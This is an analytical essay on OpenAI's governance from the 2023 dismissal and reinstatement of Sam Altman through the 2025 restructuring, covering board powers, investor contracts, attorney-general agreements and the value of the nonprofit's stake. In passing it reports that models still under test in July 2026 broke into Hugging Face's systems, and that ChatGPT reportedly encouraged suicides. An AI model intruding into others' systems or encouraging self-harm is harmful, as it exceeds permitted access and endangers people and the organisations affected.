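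On Monday, staff wrote to the directors that their handling of the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company" and threatened to move to Microsoft. About 700 employees had signed the letter by the end of that day, according to Fortune (2023), and Field puts the final count at more than 750, nearly the whole staff. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. He later testified that without his change of mind "the company would be destroyed", CTech reported. The other three remaining directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, could still have outvoted him. But to replace the staff, they would have had to find hundreds of people able to train leading AI models while every large technology company was looking for the same people.

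Many employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading the purchase of employees' shares at the $86 billion valuation. The sale was due to close in early December, and Thrive had not yet sent the money. According to Fortune (2023), the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman. Cancelling it would have cost the nonprofit nothing directly, because the buyers were paying employees and not OpenAI, but it would have hurt the people the board needed to persuade. An engineer expecting to sell $1 million of shares in a fortnight would have had to accept losing that income, perhaps for good, because of a complaint about candour that the directors would not explain.

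Other investors also pressed for Altman's return, but the 2018 investor terms would have made it hard for them to sue the directors. Their more useful threat was to withhold further funding, because OpenAI would soon need far more money than it had raised. If the directors had prevailed but driven investors away, they might have been left with a small research laboratory that could still publish safety research but had little influence over how other companies built AGI.

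### The settlement

By Tuesday the two sides were bargaining over who would sit on the next board. Altman consulted Microsoft throughout, in text messages that became public at the trial. Scott's response to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, was "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board four months later. Asked why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem.

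The texts show Microsoft, a profit-making company, screening candidates to govern a charity, but they do not show that it had the final say. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "too risky", and Summers got the seat anyway. Nadella also pointed out that the board could have ignored his opinions and that Altman had started the discussion. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter who became the new chairman, testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors.

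The new board consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. Microsoft received the observer seat it had pushed for, which let it attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, as Axios reported in *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman said the company had not lost "a single employee".

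### The March 2024 review

In December 2023, Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the investigation. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024.

According to the summary, the board's original announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons. The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors and customers. The directors had expected the dismissal to reduce problems in the management team and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. But they had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

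That last finding is less favourable to Altman than it sounds, because a board can dismiss a chief executive without being forced to, and the reviewers accepted that this one was free to do so. The summary left open whether the dismissal was a reasonable choice given what the directors knew. It also did not explain what had destroyed their trust, as Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. OpenAI never published a full report, so outsiders cannot check the findings against the evidence. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the lawyers did not produce a written report.

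The two directors overseeing the review also had a reason to avoid a damning verdict, which could have restarted the crisis. On the day the summary came out, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to the board. It also appointed Desmond-Hellmann and two other experienced executives, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, as directors and set up a whistleblower hotline.

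### Was the nonprofit's control real?

Many observers concluded that the nonprofit's control had been nominal, since the directors' decisions could stand only if staff and Microsoft accepted them. Fortune (2023) saw Altman's return as a victory for money over the nonprofit structure. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies "may not be as powerful as they appear".

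The settlement shows that the directors had some power. Nobody could dismiss them, so Altman and Microsoft needed them to agree to leave. In return, D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board for almost four months, and the company had to investigate what had happened. The directors could interrupt Altman's leadership and bargain over its terms, but they could not run OpenAI without its employees.

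Another view is that the board had real power and used it badly. Nadella called its conduct "amateur city". Sutskever said under oath that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced, and that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. The best evidence for this view is how the board handled Murati. Her complaints had helped persuade the directors, yet they announced her as Altman's successor without making sure she would defend the decision. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the dismissal and did not realise that her own support would have done so. If Murati had told the staff on Friday what she had told Sutskever, they might well have split over the dismissal.

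Preparing more thoroughly would also have been risky. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Any executive or partner the directors consulted might have warned him. If Microsoft had known a week earlier, it might have agreed to stay neutral, or it might have had its subsidiary ready by Friday. The directors had much less excuse for staying silent after the dismissal. Altman already knew that he had lost his job, and even a short list of examples would have given employees something to weigh against their loyalty to him and the value of their shares.

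On a third view, the staff were a legitimate check on four people who answered to nobody. The employees knew the company better than the outside directors did, and many had joined because of its mission. But we can't tell from the letter how many of them thought the board was wrong. According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, testified that she signed because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Each new signature gave someone in her position more reason to sign, whatever she thought of Altman. OpenAI's structure also gave employees no formal role in such a dispute, whereas Anthropic later issued its employees stock that votes on a few governance matters.

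Knowing when employees signed would help to separate these explanations. Employees were already promising to resign on Friday, before Microsoft had offered them anything, so the offer cannot explain the whole revolt. If most of those who signed decided only after Sunday night, the offer probably explains much of it. It would also help to know whether recent recruits with no shares to sell signed as readily as colleagues who expected to get rich by selling theirs in December. If they did, that would strengthen the case that the staff acted as an honest check on the board.

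The view that the board merely blundered implies that employees would have reacted differently if they had seen the evidence. Researchers could ask those who signed whether the memo and the later testimony would have changed their minds. A board that explained itself fully, had a committed successor and still had to back down would be more decisive evidence against this view. My reading is provisional, but preparation seems likely to have mattered most in this dispute because it concerned one man's honesty.

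A board that held back a profitable model would find it harder to defend the decision just by explaining it. Employees and investors would lose money even if they believed the explanation, and a partner with enough computers could still offer to continue the work.

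## 2024 to May 2025: OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control and its reversal

The nonprofit kept legal control of the company after Altman's return, but within a year OpenAI was preparing to end that control. On 27 December 2024 the new board published a plan to turn the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, while the attorneys general of Delaware and California were reviewing the plan, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

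### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI said the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would lose its say over who decided how to build and release AGI. It would also exchange its claim on profits above the investors' caps for ordinary shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. ProMarket (2025) describes the result as a minority stake. According to Fortune (2024), the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licences was also likely to change.

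In return, the nonprofit would become very rich. It would hire its own leadership and staff and fund charitable work in health care, education and science, but its listed duties did not include supervising AI. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, worried that having a well-funded charity alongside it would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He wanted the original mission to influence product decisions such as pricing and safety measures.

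OpenAI's main reason was that it needed to raise more money. Its competitors were spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI said investors on that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. This was only partly true, because the board could already consider investors' interests when doing so helped the mission. The structure only stopped it from favouring them at the mission's expense.

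### What the investors' contracts required

OpenAI had already promised investors that it would change its structure. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would get $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December if it had recapitalised its "economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise the December payment would fall to $10 billion.

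A waterfall is the order in which a business pays out its profits, which at OpenAI depended on the caps. If OpenAI had missed both deadlines, it would have lost $20 billion of new money and might have had to refund up to $6.6 billion. The nonprofit's directors ultimately controlled the company that signed these contracts, so they were in charge when keeping the existing structure became very expensive.

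But SoftBank's published condition concerned how profits were divided and did not mention who controlled the company. Press reports were less precise; Singh (2025), in *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion*, described the condition as a change to a for-profit company. Critics of the plan noticed that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the caps, but not why removing them required the nonprofit to give up control.

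Later events support the critics. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its own share in December 2025, two months after a restructuring that left the nonprofit in control, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI's biggest funding deal of the period therefore did not depend on ending that control. Other investors may have been less willing to accept OpenAI's structure. OpenAI's lawyers told California that many had declined to invest because it did not offer traditional equity, though the lawyers named none. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 also gave investors an obvious reason to prefer directors elected by shareholders.

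### Control as a charitable asset

The fullest legal case against the plan was an open letter that the campaign Not For Private Gain (2025) addressed to the two attorneys general in April. More than 30 people signed it, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig, and ten former OpenAI employees.

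Their argument begins with the nonprofit's founding document, which gives its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. Greg Brockman had said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". A charity with this purpose can use control of a leading AI company in ways an ordinary investor has no reason to, such as delaying a model, making it available cheaply, or handing it to a government. On this view, the nonprofit's power to choose OpenAI's directors is an asset it holds for the public, as another charity might hold a building or an endowment.

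By law, a nonprofit's board must sell its assets at fair market value, as the nonprofit-law scholar Ellen Aprill explained in *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI had described the deal as an exchange of the nonprofit's "current economic interest" for shares, and the signatories pointed out that this put no value on control. Suppose the nonprofit's rights to future profit were worth $40 billion, and a buyer would pay another $20 billion to choose the directors. If the nonprofit took $40 billion of shares for both, it would be giving $20 billion away.

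An extra $20 billion would not have satisfied the signatories, because a charity must also use its assets for the purpose for which it received them. Not For Private Gain cites California cases in which judges asked whether a new use fitted the original purpose, not whether it was a good use. Funding clinics and schools is admirable, but it does not influence how AGI is developed. The signatories conceded that money can in principle buy influence over AI, but thought that in practice no sum could buy as much as the nonprofit already had. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

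They also had a precedent from Pennsylvania, though it does not bind Delaware's judges. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the Hershey charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in Hershey Foods, and the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. The trust exists to run a school, and owning a chocolate company is not obviously necessary for that. The company OpenAI's nonprofit controlled was much more closely connected to the nonprofit's purpose.

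In Delaware the key authority was *Oberly v. Kirby*. The signatories read it to mean that a charity's directors have no power to approve a deal that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to its purpose, even if they have no personal interest in the deal. OpenAI could have accepted that rule but disputed the threat, arguing that running out of capital would also hurt the mission because the nonprofit would then control a laboratory that no longer mattered.

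The signatories answered that this assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI before its competitors do. They doubted it, citing reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing and had never given a safety team the 20% of its computing power that it promised. OpenAI's best claim to be safer than its competitors was that a nonprofit with a duty to the public controlled it, and the plan would have ended that control. OpenAI's Charter also commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first and to help that rival instead, so winning the race was never supposed to be OpenAI's purpose.

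A harder objection is that the nonprofit's control may have been weak. Its directors had used their main power in 2023 and had to back down within five days. If they could not really stop the company, tens of billions of dollars for safety research might have served the mission better than control they dared not use. The signatories replied that OpenAI's failings were a reason to enforce the nonprofit's duty. They asked the attorneys general to ensure that the board had enough staff, expertise and information to stand up to management, and to remove any director who had undermined its independence. This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on officials doing a great deal of work, and by asking for these measures the signatories conceded that formal control was not enough.

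### Musk's bid

On 10 February 2025, two months before the open letter, Elon Musk led a group of investors, including his own AI company xAI, in a $97.375 billion bid for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid* (2025). Nobody had published a value for the nonprofit's assets, and Musk's bid was an attempt to put a price on what it was giving up. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that if the board meant to make OpenAI fully for-profit, the charity must get fair compensation for losing "control over the most transformative technology of our time". A board that turned down $97 billion and then accepted shares worth much less from its own company would have had to justify that choice to two attorneys general.

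The offer was about 62% of the $157 billion at which investors had valued the whole company in October. It was a poor measure of what control was worth, because a buyer of the nonprofit's assets would also have got its profit rights, and the bid did not include a separate price for each. Musk also ran a competitor and was suing OpenAI, so he might have been willing to pay extra to disrupt it, or might never have expected to pay at all. He soon offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan.

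The board unanimously rejected the offer that Friday. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was "not for sale", and its lawyer wrote that the proposal was "not in the best interests of OAI's mission", according to CBS News' *OpenAI unanimously rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 billion takeover bid*. TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company* reports that the board had also questioned whether the bid was genuine.

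The board's refusal of $97 billion for control was easy to defend, but it helped the critics' argument. If the mission could justify that refusal, then price alone could not justify the board's own plan to give up control, which also had to serve the mission. OpenAI could fairly say that handing control to a rival is different from letting a company's own shareholders elect its board. But it would then have had to show that those shareholders would look after humanity's interests better than the nonprofit could.

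### The May 2025 announcement

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. Most of the December plan stayed in place, including the conversion of the business to a PBC.

| | Structure in 2024 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit | PBC, without the nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares |
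| Nonprofit's financial interest | Capped stake, plus everything above the caps | Shares | Shares |
| Directors' duty in the business | Mission before profit | Balance under PBC law | Balance under PBC law |

Altman told staff that the caps had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. The cost of the exchange to the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the other holders' caps total $250 billion and the nonprofit exchanges its claim on the excess for a quarter of the shares. If the business pays out $300 billion, the nonprofit gets $50 billion under the caps and $75 billion as a shareholder. If it pays out $2 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.75 trillion under the caps but only $500 billion as a shareholder. With total caps *C* and a shareholding *s*, the two arrangements are equal at a payout of *C*/(1 − *s*),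 which here is about $333 billion. Shares are therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, and far worse if it succeeds on the scale its founders worried about. Not For Private Gain (2026) called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", while acknowledging that it gave the nonprofit a large and valuable stake.

The announcement left the size of the nonprofit's stake to financial advisers, and OpenAI still had to discuss the details with Microsoft and the attorneys general. It was also unclear how much control the nonprofit would have in practice, since the directors it chose would no longer have to put the mission first. In August, Hinton, Lessig, nine former OpenAI employees and dozens of nonprofits were still asking the company to answer seven questions about its plans, according to Encode, an advocacy group. In October, the attorneys general partly addressed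 the directors' weaker duty to the mission by requiring them to consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security.

### OpenAI's reply to its critics

Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, in response to a petition that nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had filed on 9 April. They were not responding to the open letter, which made some of the same arguments. The petitioners wanted Bonta to block the restructuring, have the charity's assets properly valued, and move them to charities independent of OpenAI.

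The petitioners had accurately described the December plan, which still stood when they wrote in April. By the time the lawyers said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its core work, OpenAI had dropped that plan, and the statement was correct. The lawyers were more specific than the announcement about what control would now include. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company.

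On the central legal question, the lawyers said that the nonprofit's charitable assets consisted "principally" of its equity in the business, and that nobody had diverted that equity to private use. If equity is the main asset, a fair exchange of one kind of equity for another does the charity no harm. The lawyers did not explain how the nonprofit's control fit into this argument, though elsewhere in the letter they relied on that control to keep the company faithful to its mission. They no longer had to explain it, because the nonprofit was keeping control. They called Musk's bid irrelevant for the same reason, and also called it a "sham".

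The lawyers also attacked the critics' motives. They wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative", and that many of them, including Musk, would profit hugely if OpenAI failed. That was plausible about Musk, who had raised more than $12 billion for xAI. The lawyers offered no evidence that the petitioning charities and unions would gain anything, and said only that their positions echoed those of competitors. Even a self-interested critic can be right about the law, and the December plan would have ended nonprofit control.

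### Why OpenAI changed course

OpenAI said it had decided to keep nonprofit control "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general's offices. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the officials a larger role, saying that OpenAI changed its plan "after engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Bonta. Officials have a reason to claim credit and companies have a reason to appear cooperative, but both accounts agree that the attorneys general influenced the decision.

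The timing fits too. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, before the board had published its plan, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the plan. The investors' deadlines strengthened her position. OpenAI needed to restructure by about the end of 2025 to collect all of SoftBank's money, so an attorney general could seriously harm it with a lawsuit that only caused delay. This made it risky for OpenAI to restructure without the two offices' agreement.

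Anyone else's contribution is harder to judge. The civic groups' petition and the open letter both came in April, months into the reviews, so they cannot have started them. They may have sharpened the legal arguments, and they made it more awkward for two elected officials to approve the plan without objection. Fortune (2025) reported that a federal judge had dismissed some of the claims in Musk's lawsuit the week before the announcement but sent others to trial. OpenAI did not credit the lawsuit, but it would have been unlikely to do so even if the lawsuit had been decisive. The correspondence between OpenAI and the two offices would show whether either office had threatened to sue, and on what grounds.

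Because OpenAI withdrew its plan, no court ruled on whether a charity may sell control of an AGI developer at any price.

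## October 2025: the terms on which the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it in return for written commitments. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The commitments to California are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and those to Delaware are in a Statement of No Objection. The two agreements contain much the same terms, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions. OpenAI also wrote some of the terms into OpenAI Group's charter.

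### Choosing and removing directors

The Foundation holds Class N common stock, a special class of OpenAI Group shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. With only ordinary shares, it would have been a large minority voter alongside Microsoft.

The Foundation can also remove directors, at any time according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but this right is not exclusive. As Not For Private Gain explain, the charter lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Under Delaware's default rule, only the Foundation could have removed directors without cause. Early reports, including Transformer's, described both appointment and removal as the Foundation's sole right, but the memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointment.

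If each share carries one vote and a removal requires two-thirds of all votes, the Foundation can currently vote its 26% against it, and supporters would then need about 90% of the other shares, which they cannot reach without Microsoft. This protection weakens as OpenAI issues new shares. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, supporters would need only about 74% of the other shares. The Foundation must approve most new stock that votes on electing directors, but OpenAI Group can issue Class B shares to buy another company without that approval.

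Investors who dismissed a director could not choose the replacement, because the Foundation would fill the seat. OpenAI Group began with eight directors, so investors could remove two in a year, but the Foundation might replace them with two who held the same views. The clause is more useful to investors as a threat, because a director considering delaying a profitable model would know that it could lead to dismissal, and the Foundation might compromise to avoid a public fight with the people financing the company.

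Dismissing the chief executive also became harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports a court filing by David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Elon Musk's side. According to Schizer, bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors for a dismissal, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board had been enough before. A little over a third of those non-employee directors can therefore keep a chief executive in office. The Foundation could replace them first, but that extra step would give opponents of the dismissal more time, and in November 2023 the nonprofit's directors lost control of events within a weekend.

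Class N stock also carries a set of vetoes. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its governance guidelines or the part of its charter that states the mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

An ordinary PBC has no such guardian for its public purpose. But the Foundation keeps its appointment power and vetoes only while it holds the stock, and under the memorandum the Foundation's own board decides whether to give that stock up.

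### The mission-only duty

PBC law requires directors to balance the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain had warned in May that OpenAI's directors would therefore not have to prioritize the mission unless the charter changed this default. The attorneys general obtained that change only for safety and security issues. On those, OpenAI Group's directors must consider the mission alone, and not stockholders' "pecuniary interests."

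Suppose OpenAI's testers want to delay a new model by three months to find out whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the delay would cost $3 billion in revenue. Directors of an ordinary PBC could lawfully weigh the lost revenue against the risk, but OpenAI Group's directors may not consider the investors' loss. They normally do weigh investors' interests against other considerations when they set subscription prices or approve a data centre.

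The directors' duty therefore depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, a term the agreements do not define. They specify only that it includes everything the members of the safety committee do in that role. The amount of computing power for safety research and the date on which OpenAI starts training its next model could each be classified either way. Not For Private Gain regretted that the duty did not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company may oppose a safety law because compliance would be expensive. OpenAI Group's directors initially decide how to classify each question, and therefore which duty they owe.

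The mission is also open to interpretation. A director who sincerely believes that OpenAI will handle AGI more carefully than its competitors, and that it needs revenue to stay ahead of them, could approve a hurried release for the mission's sake. The duty forbids directors from treating investors' gains as a reason in themselves, but it is much harder to stop them from treating money as a means to the mission. OpenAI had used this argument to justify its whole December 2024 plan.

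The agreements give the mission a little more content. OpenAI Group must publish the OpenAI Charter and follow its principles in carrying out the mission. One is a promise to help a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first instead of competing with it. A lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to be legally binding.

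Enforcing the mission-only duty would be awkward. Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over how a PBC's directors balance interests. The Foundation easily qualifies, but nearly all its directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be suing themselves. Other investors have no financial reason to sue if the board puts profit ahead of the mission. That leaves the attorneys general, who supervise the Foundation and can hold it to its commitments. Removing the duty from the charter would require the Foundation's approval and would probably also breach the memorandum unless California consented.

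### The safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board, so OpenAI Group's management cannot abolish it. If a PBC set up its own safety committee, its board could usually abolish it when it became inconvenient. The Foundation and OpenAI Group had to sign a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security.

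The committee can order precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds for release. Management therefore cannot settle a dispute by showing that the model met them. The thresholds cover only dangers that someone thought to measure in advance, and the committee may act on other evidence.

Outsiders cannot tell exactly how far the approval right extends. The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, and the contract must be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring. OpenAI has to send the contract and any material amendments to California's attorney general, but it does not have to publish them. Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking for the contract's wording and the resolution almost a year later.

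The published wording is clearest about releases. It also lets the committee review how OpenAI develops models, and a "mitigation measure" could well include pausing a training run or restricting a model's use inside the company. But a director who opposed such a measure could argue that the text mentions stopping only releases. Whether the committee's powers extend beyond releases became important in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

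Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all its board and committee meetings. Kolter receives everything its directors regularly receive and anything else they see about the safety of AI or AGI. The committee's other members may sit on both boards.

Under a separate agreement, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and OpenAI Group cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's consent. This goes well beyond anything in PBC law, and it addresses the problem Aghion and Tirole described, in which a board has the final say but knows too little to use it. The Foundation still has to request the support, and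 the agreements do not require the committee to hire full-time staff or outside experts. Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee thousands of employees without both.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of OpenAI Group. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The agreements required a second person to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. If the board stayed at nine directors, seven could still sit on both boards. PBC law has no rule on overlapping boards, and the limit in the agreements is mild.

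The overlap undermines most of the Foundation's other powers. Its directors owe their loyalty to the mission and the public, but when they act as OpenAI Group directors they must also weigh investors' returns, except on safety and security. If the Foundation considered removing OpenAI Group's directors for neglecting the mission, most of the people voting would be judging their own conduct. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and remove would be "effectively meaningless" as a form of nonprofit control, and would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against Musk's takeover bid.

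Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was less worried, according to Obsolete, because Foundation directors have a legal duty to the mission whatever other seats they hold, and the attorneys general can enforce it. But to enforce it, an official would have to find out what the directors considered, and a director who approved a model for commercial reasons is unlikely to write that down. Not For Private Gain therefore asked the attorneys general to make the committee record its reasons for important decisions when it made them.

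The agreements' remedy is annual training for people who sit on both boards, so that they know which duty applies to which decision. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so these directors learn about their duties to the Foundation partly from an officer of the company.

A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, which ordinary PBC law does not require. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgement, but OpenAI Group's board decides which relationships are disqualifying. Obsolete questioned the independence of four of the original eight directors: Sam Altman, who is an employee, and Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its growth. If none of the four were independent, the board would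 not have had an independent majority. OpenAI classed everyone except Altman as independent, and the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead.

### How the attorneys general can enforce the terms

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's charter;
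- a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights;
- moving either organisation's headquarters out of California.

A notice that omits material facts does not start the notice period. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal, and the Foundation pays their reasonable costs. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. These notice terms give neither office a veto. An attorney general who objects has about three weeks to persuade OpenAI to reconsider or prepare to go to court.

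The list does not cover some important changes. It does not apply when OpenAI Group dilutes the Foundation's stake by selling new shares, unless the sale counts as a change of control. A separate clause requires notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, but does not specify how many days' notice.

The attorneys general also get regular information. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's office twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least annually, whereas PBC law requires only a report to stockholders every two years. The memorandum does not specify what the report must measure, so the company can choose the measures that suit it.

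Some commitments are too vague to have much effect. OpenAI agreed to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, without naming any. The two offices had been angriest about this subject. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they wrote to the board that safe deployment was part of OpenAI's charitable mission and that they would enforce it, according to Obsolete.

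California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine or automatic penalty, so a judge would have to decide what to order. It has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own. But a future attorney general, who might need OpenAI's goodwill or have other priorities, could agree to end it. The parties are the attorney general and the Foundation, so an ordinary Californian has little basis for suing under it. Renny Hwang, a lawyer at OpenAI's operating company, signed for the nonprofit.

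### The exchange of the cap for shares

After the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at a valuation of $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. Microsoft's share would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, according to OpenAI (2025). All shareholders now hold ordinary stock with no cap on its value, and the Foundation has lost its claim to profits above the former caps.

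The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. According to OpenAI, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the payout grows with the price above that level. A tenfold rise over 15 years means growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion.

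The earlier comparison of caps with shares can now use the final figure of 26%. If *V* is the value that OpenAI eventually has to share out and *C* is the total of everyone else's capped claims, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C* under the caps, and would now receive 0.26*V*. The caps would have paid it more once *V* exceeded *C*/0.74, which is about $1.35 trillion if *C* is $1 trillion.

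| Value to share out | Nonprofit under caps of $1 trillion | Foundation with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8 trillion |

The last row uses a figure that Obsolete derived from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. The $1 trillion total for the caps is illustrative, because OpenAI has not published the actual total. The caps in the filings from Musk's lawsuit, most of them set by January 2023, added up to about $250 billion. With that total, the crossing would come at $338 billion, below what investors already thought OpenAI was worth. Caps for later investors and the annual increase in one of Microsoft's caps probably raised the total.

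The calculation treats *V* as known, which makes the caps look worse for the nonprofit than they were. A claim on a company's extreme success is worth more when the company's future is more uncertain. Suppose OpenAI has a 90% chance of ending up worth $100 billion and a 10% chance of $8 trillion. Its average value is $890 billion, and at that value the table suggests the nonprofit would get nothing from the caps. But if OpenAI reached $8 trillion, the nonprofit would collect $7 trillion, so its claim is worth $700 billion on average, compared with $231 billion for a 26% stake.

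The sum also omits the nonprofit's capped stake under the old terms, which Not For Private Gain put at about 2% of the equity, based on 2023 press reports. New share sales will shrink the Foundation's 26% stake. The warrant would raise the Foundation's figure in the bottom two rows, but a few hundred billion dollars would cover only a small part of the $2.7 trillion gap at a $5 trillion valuation.

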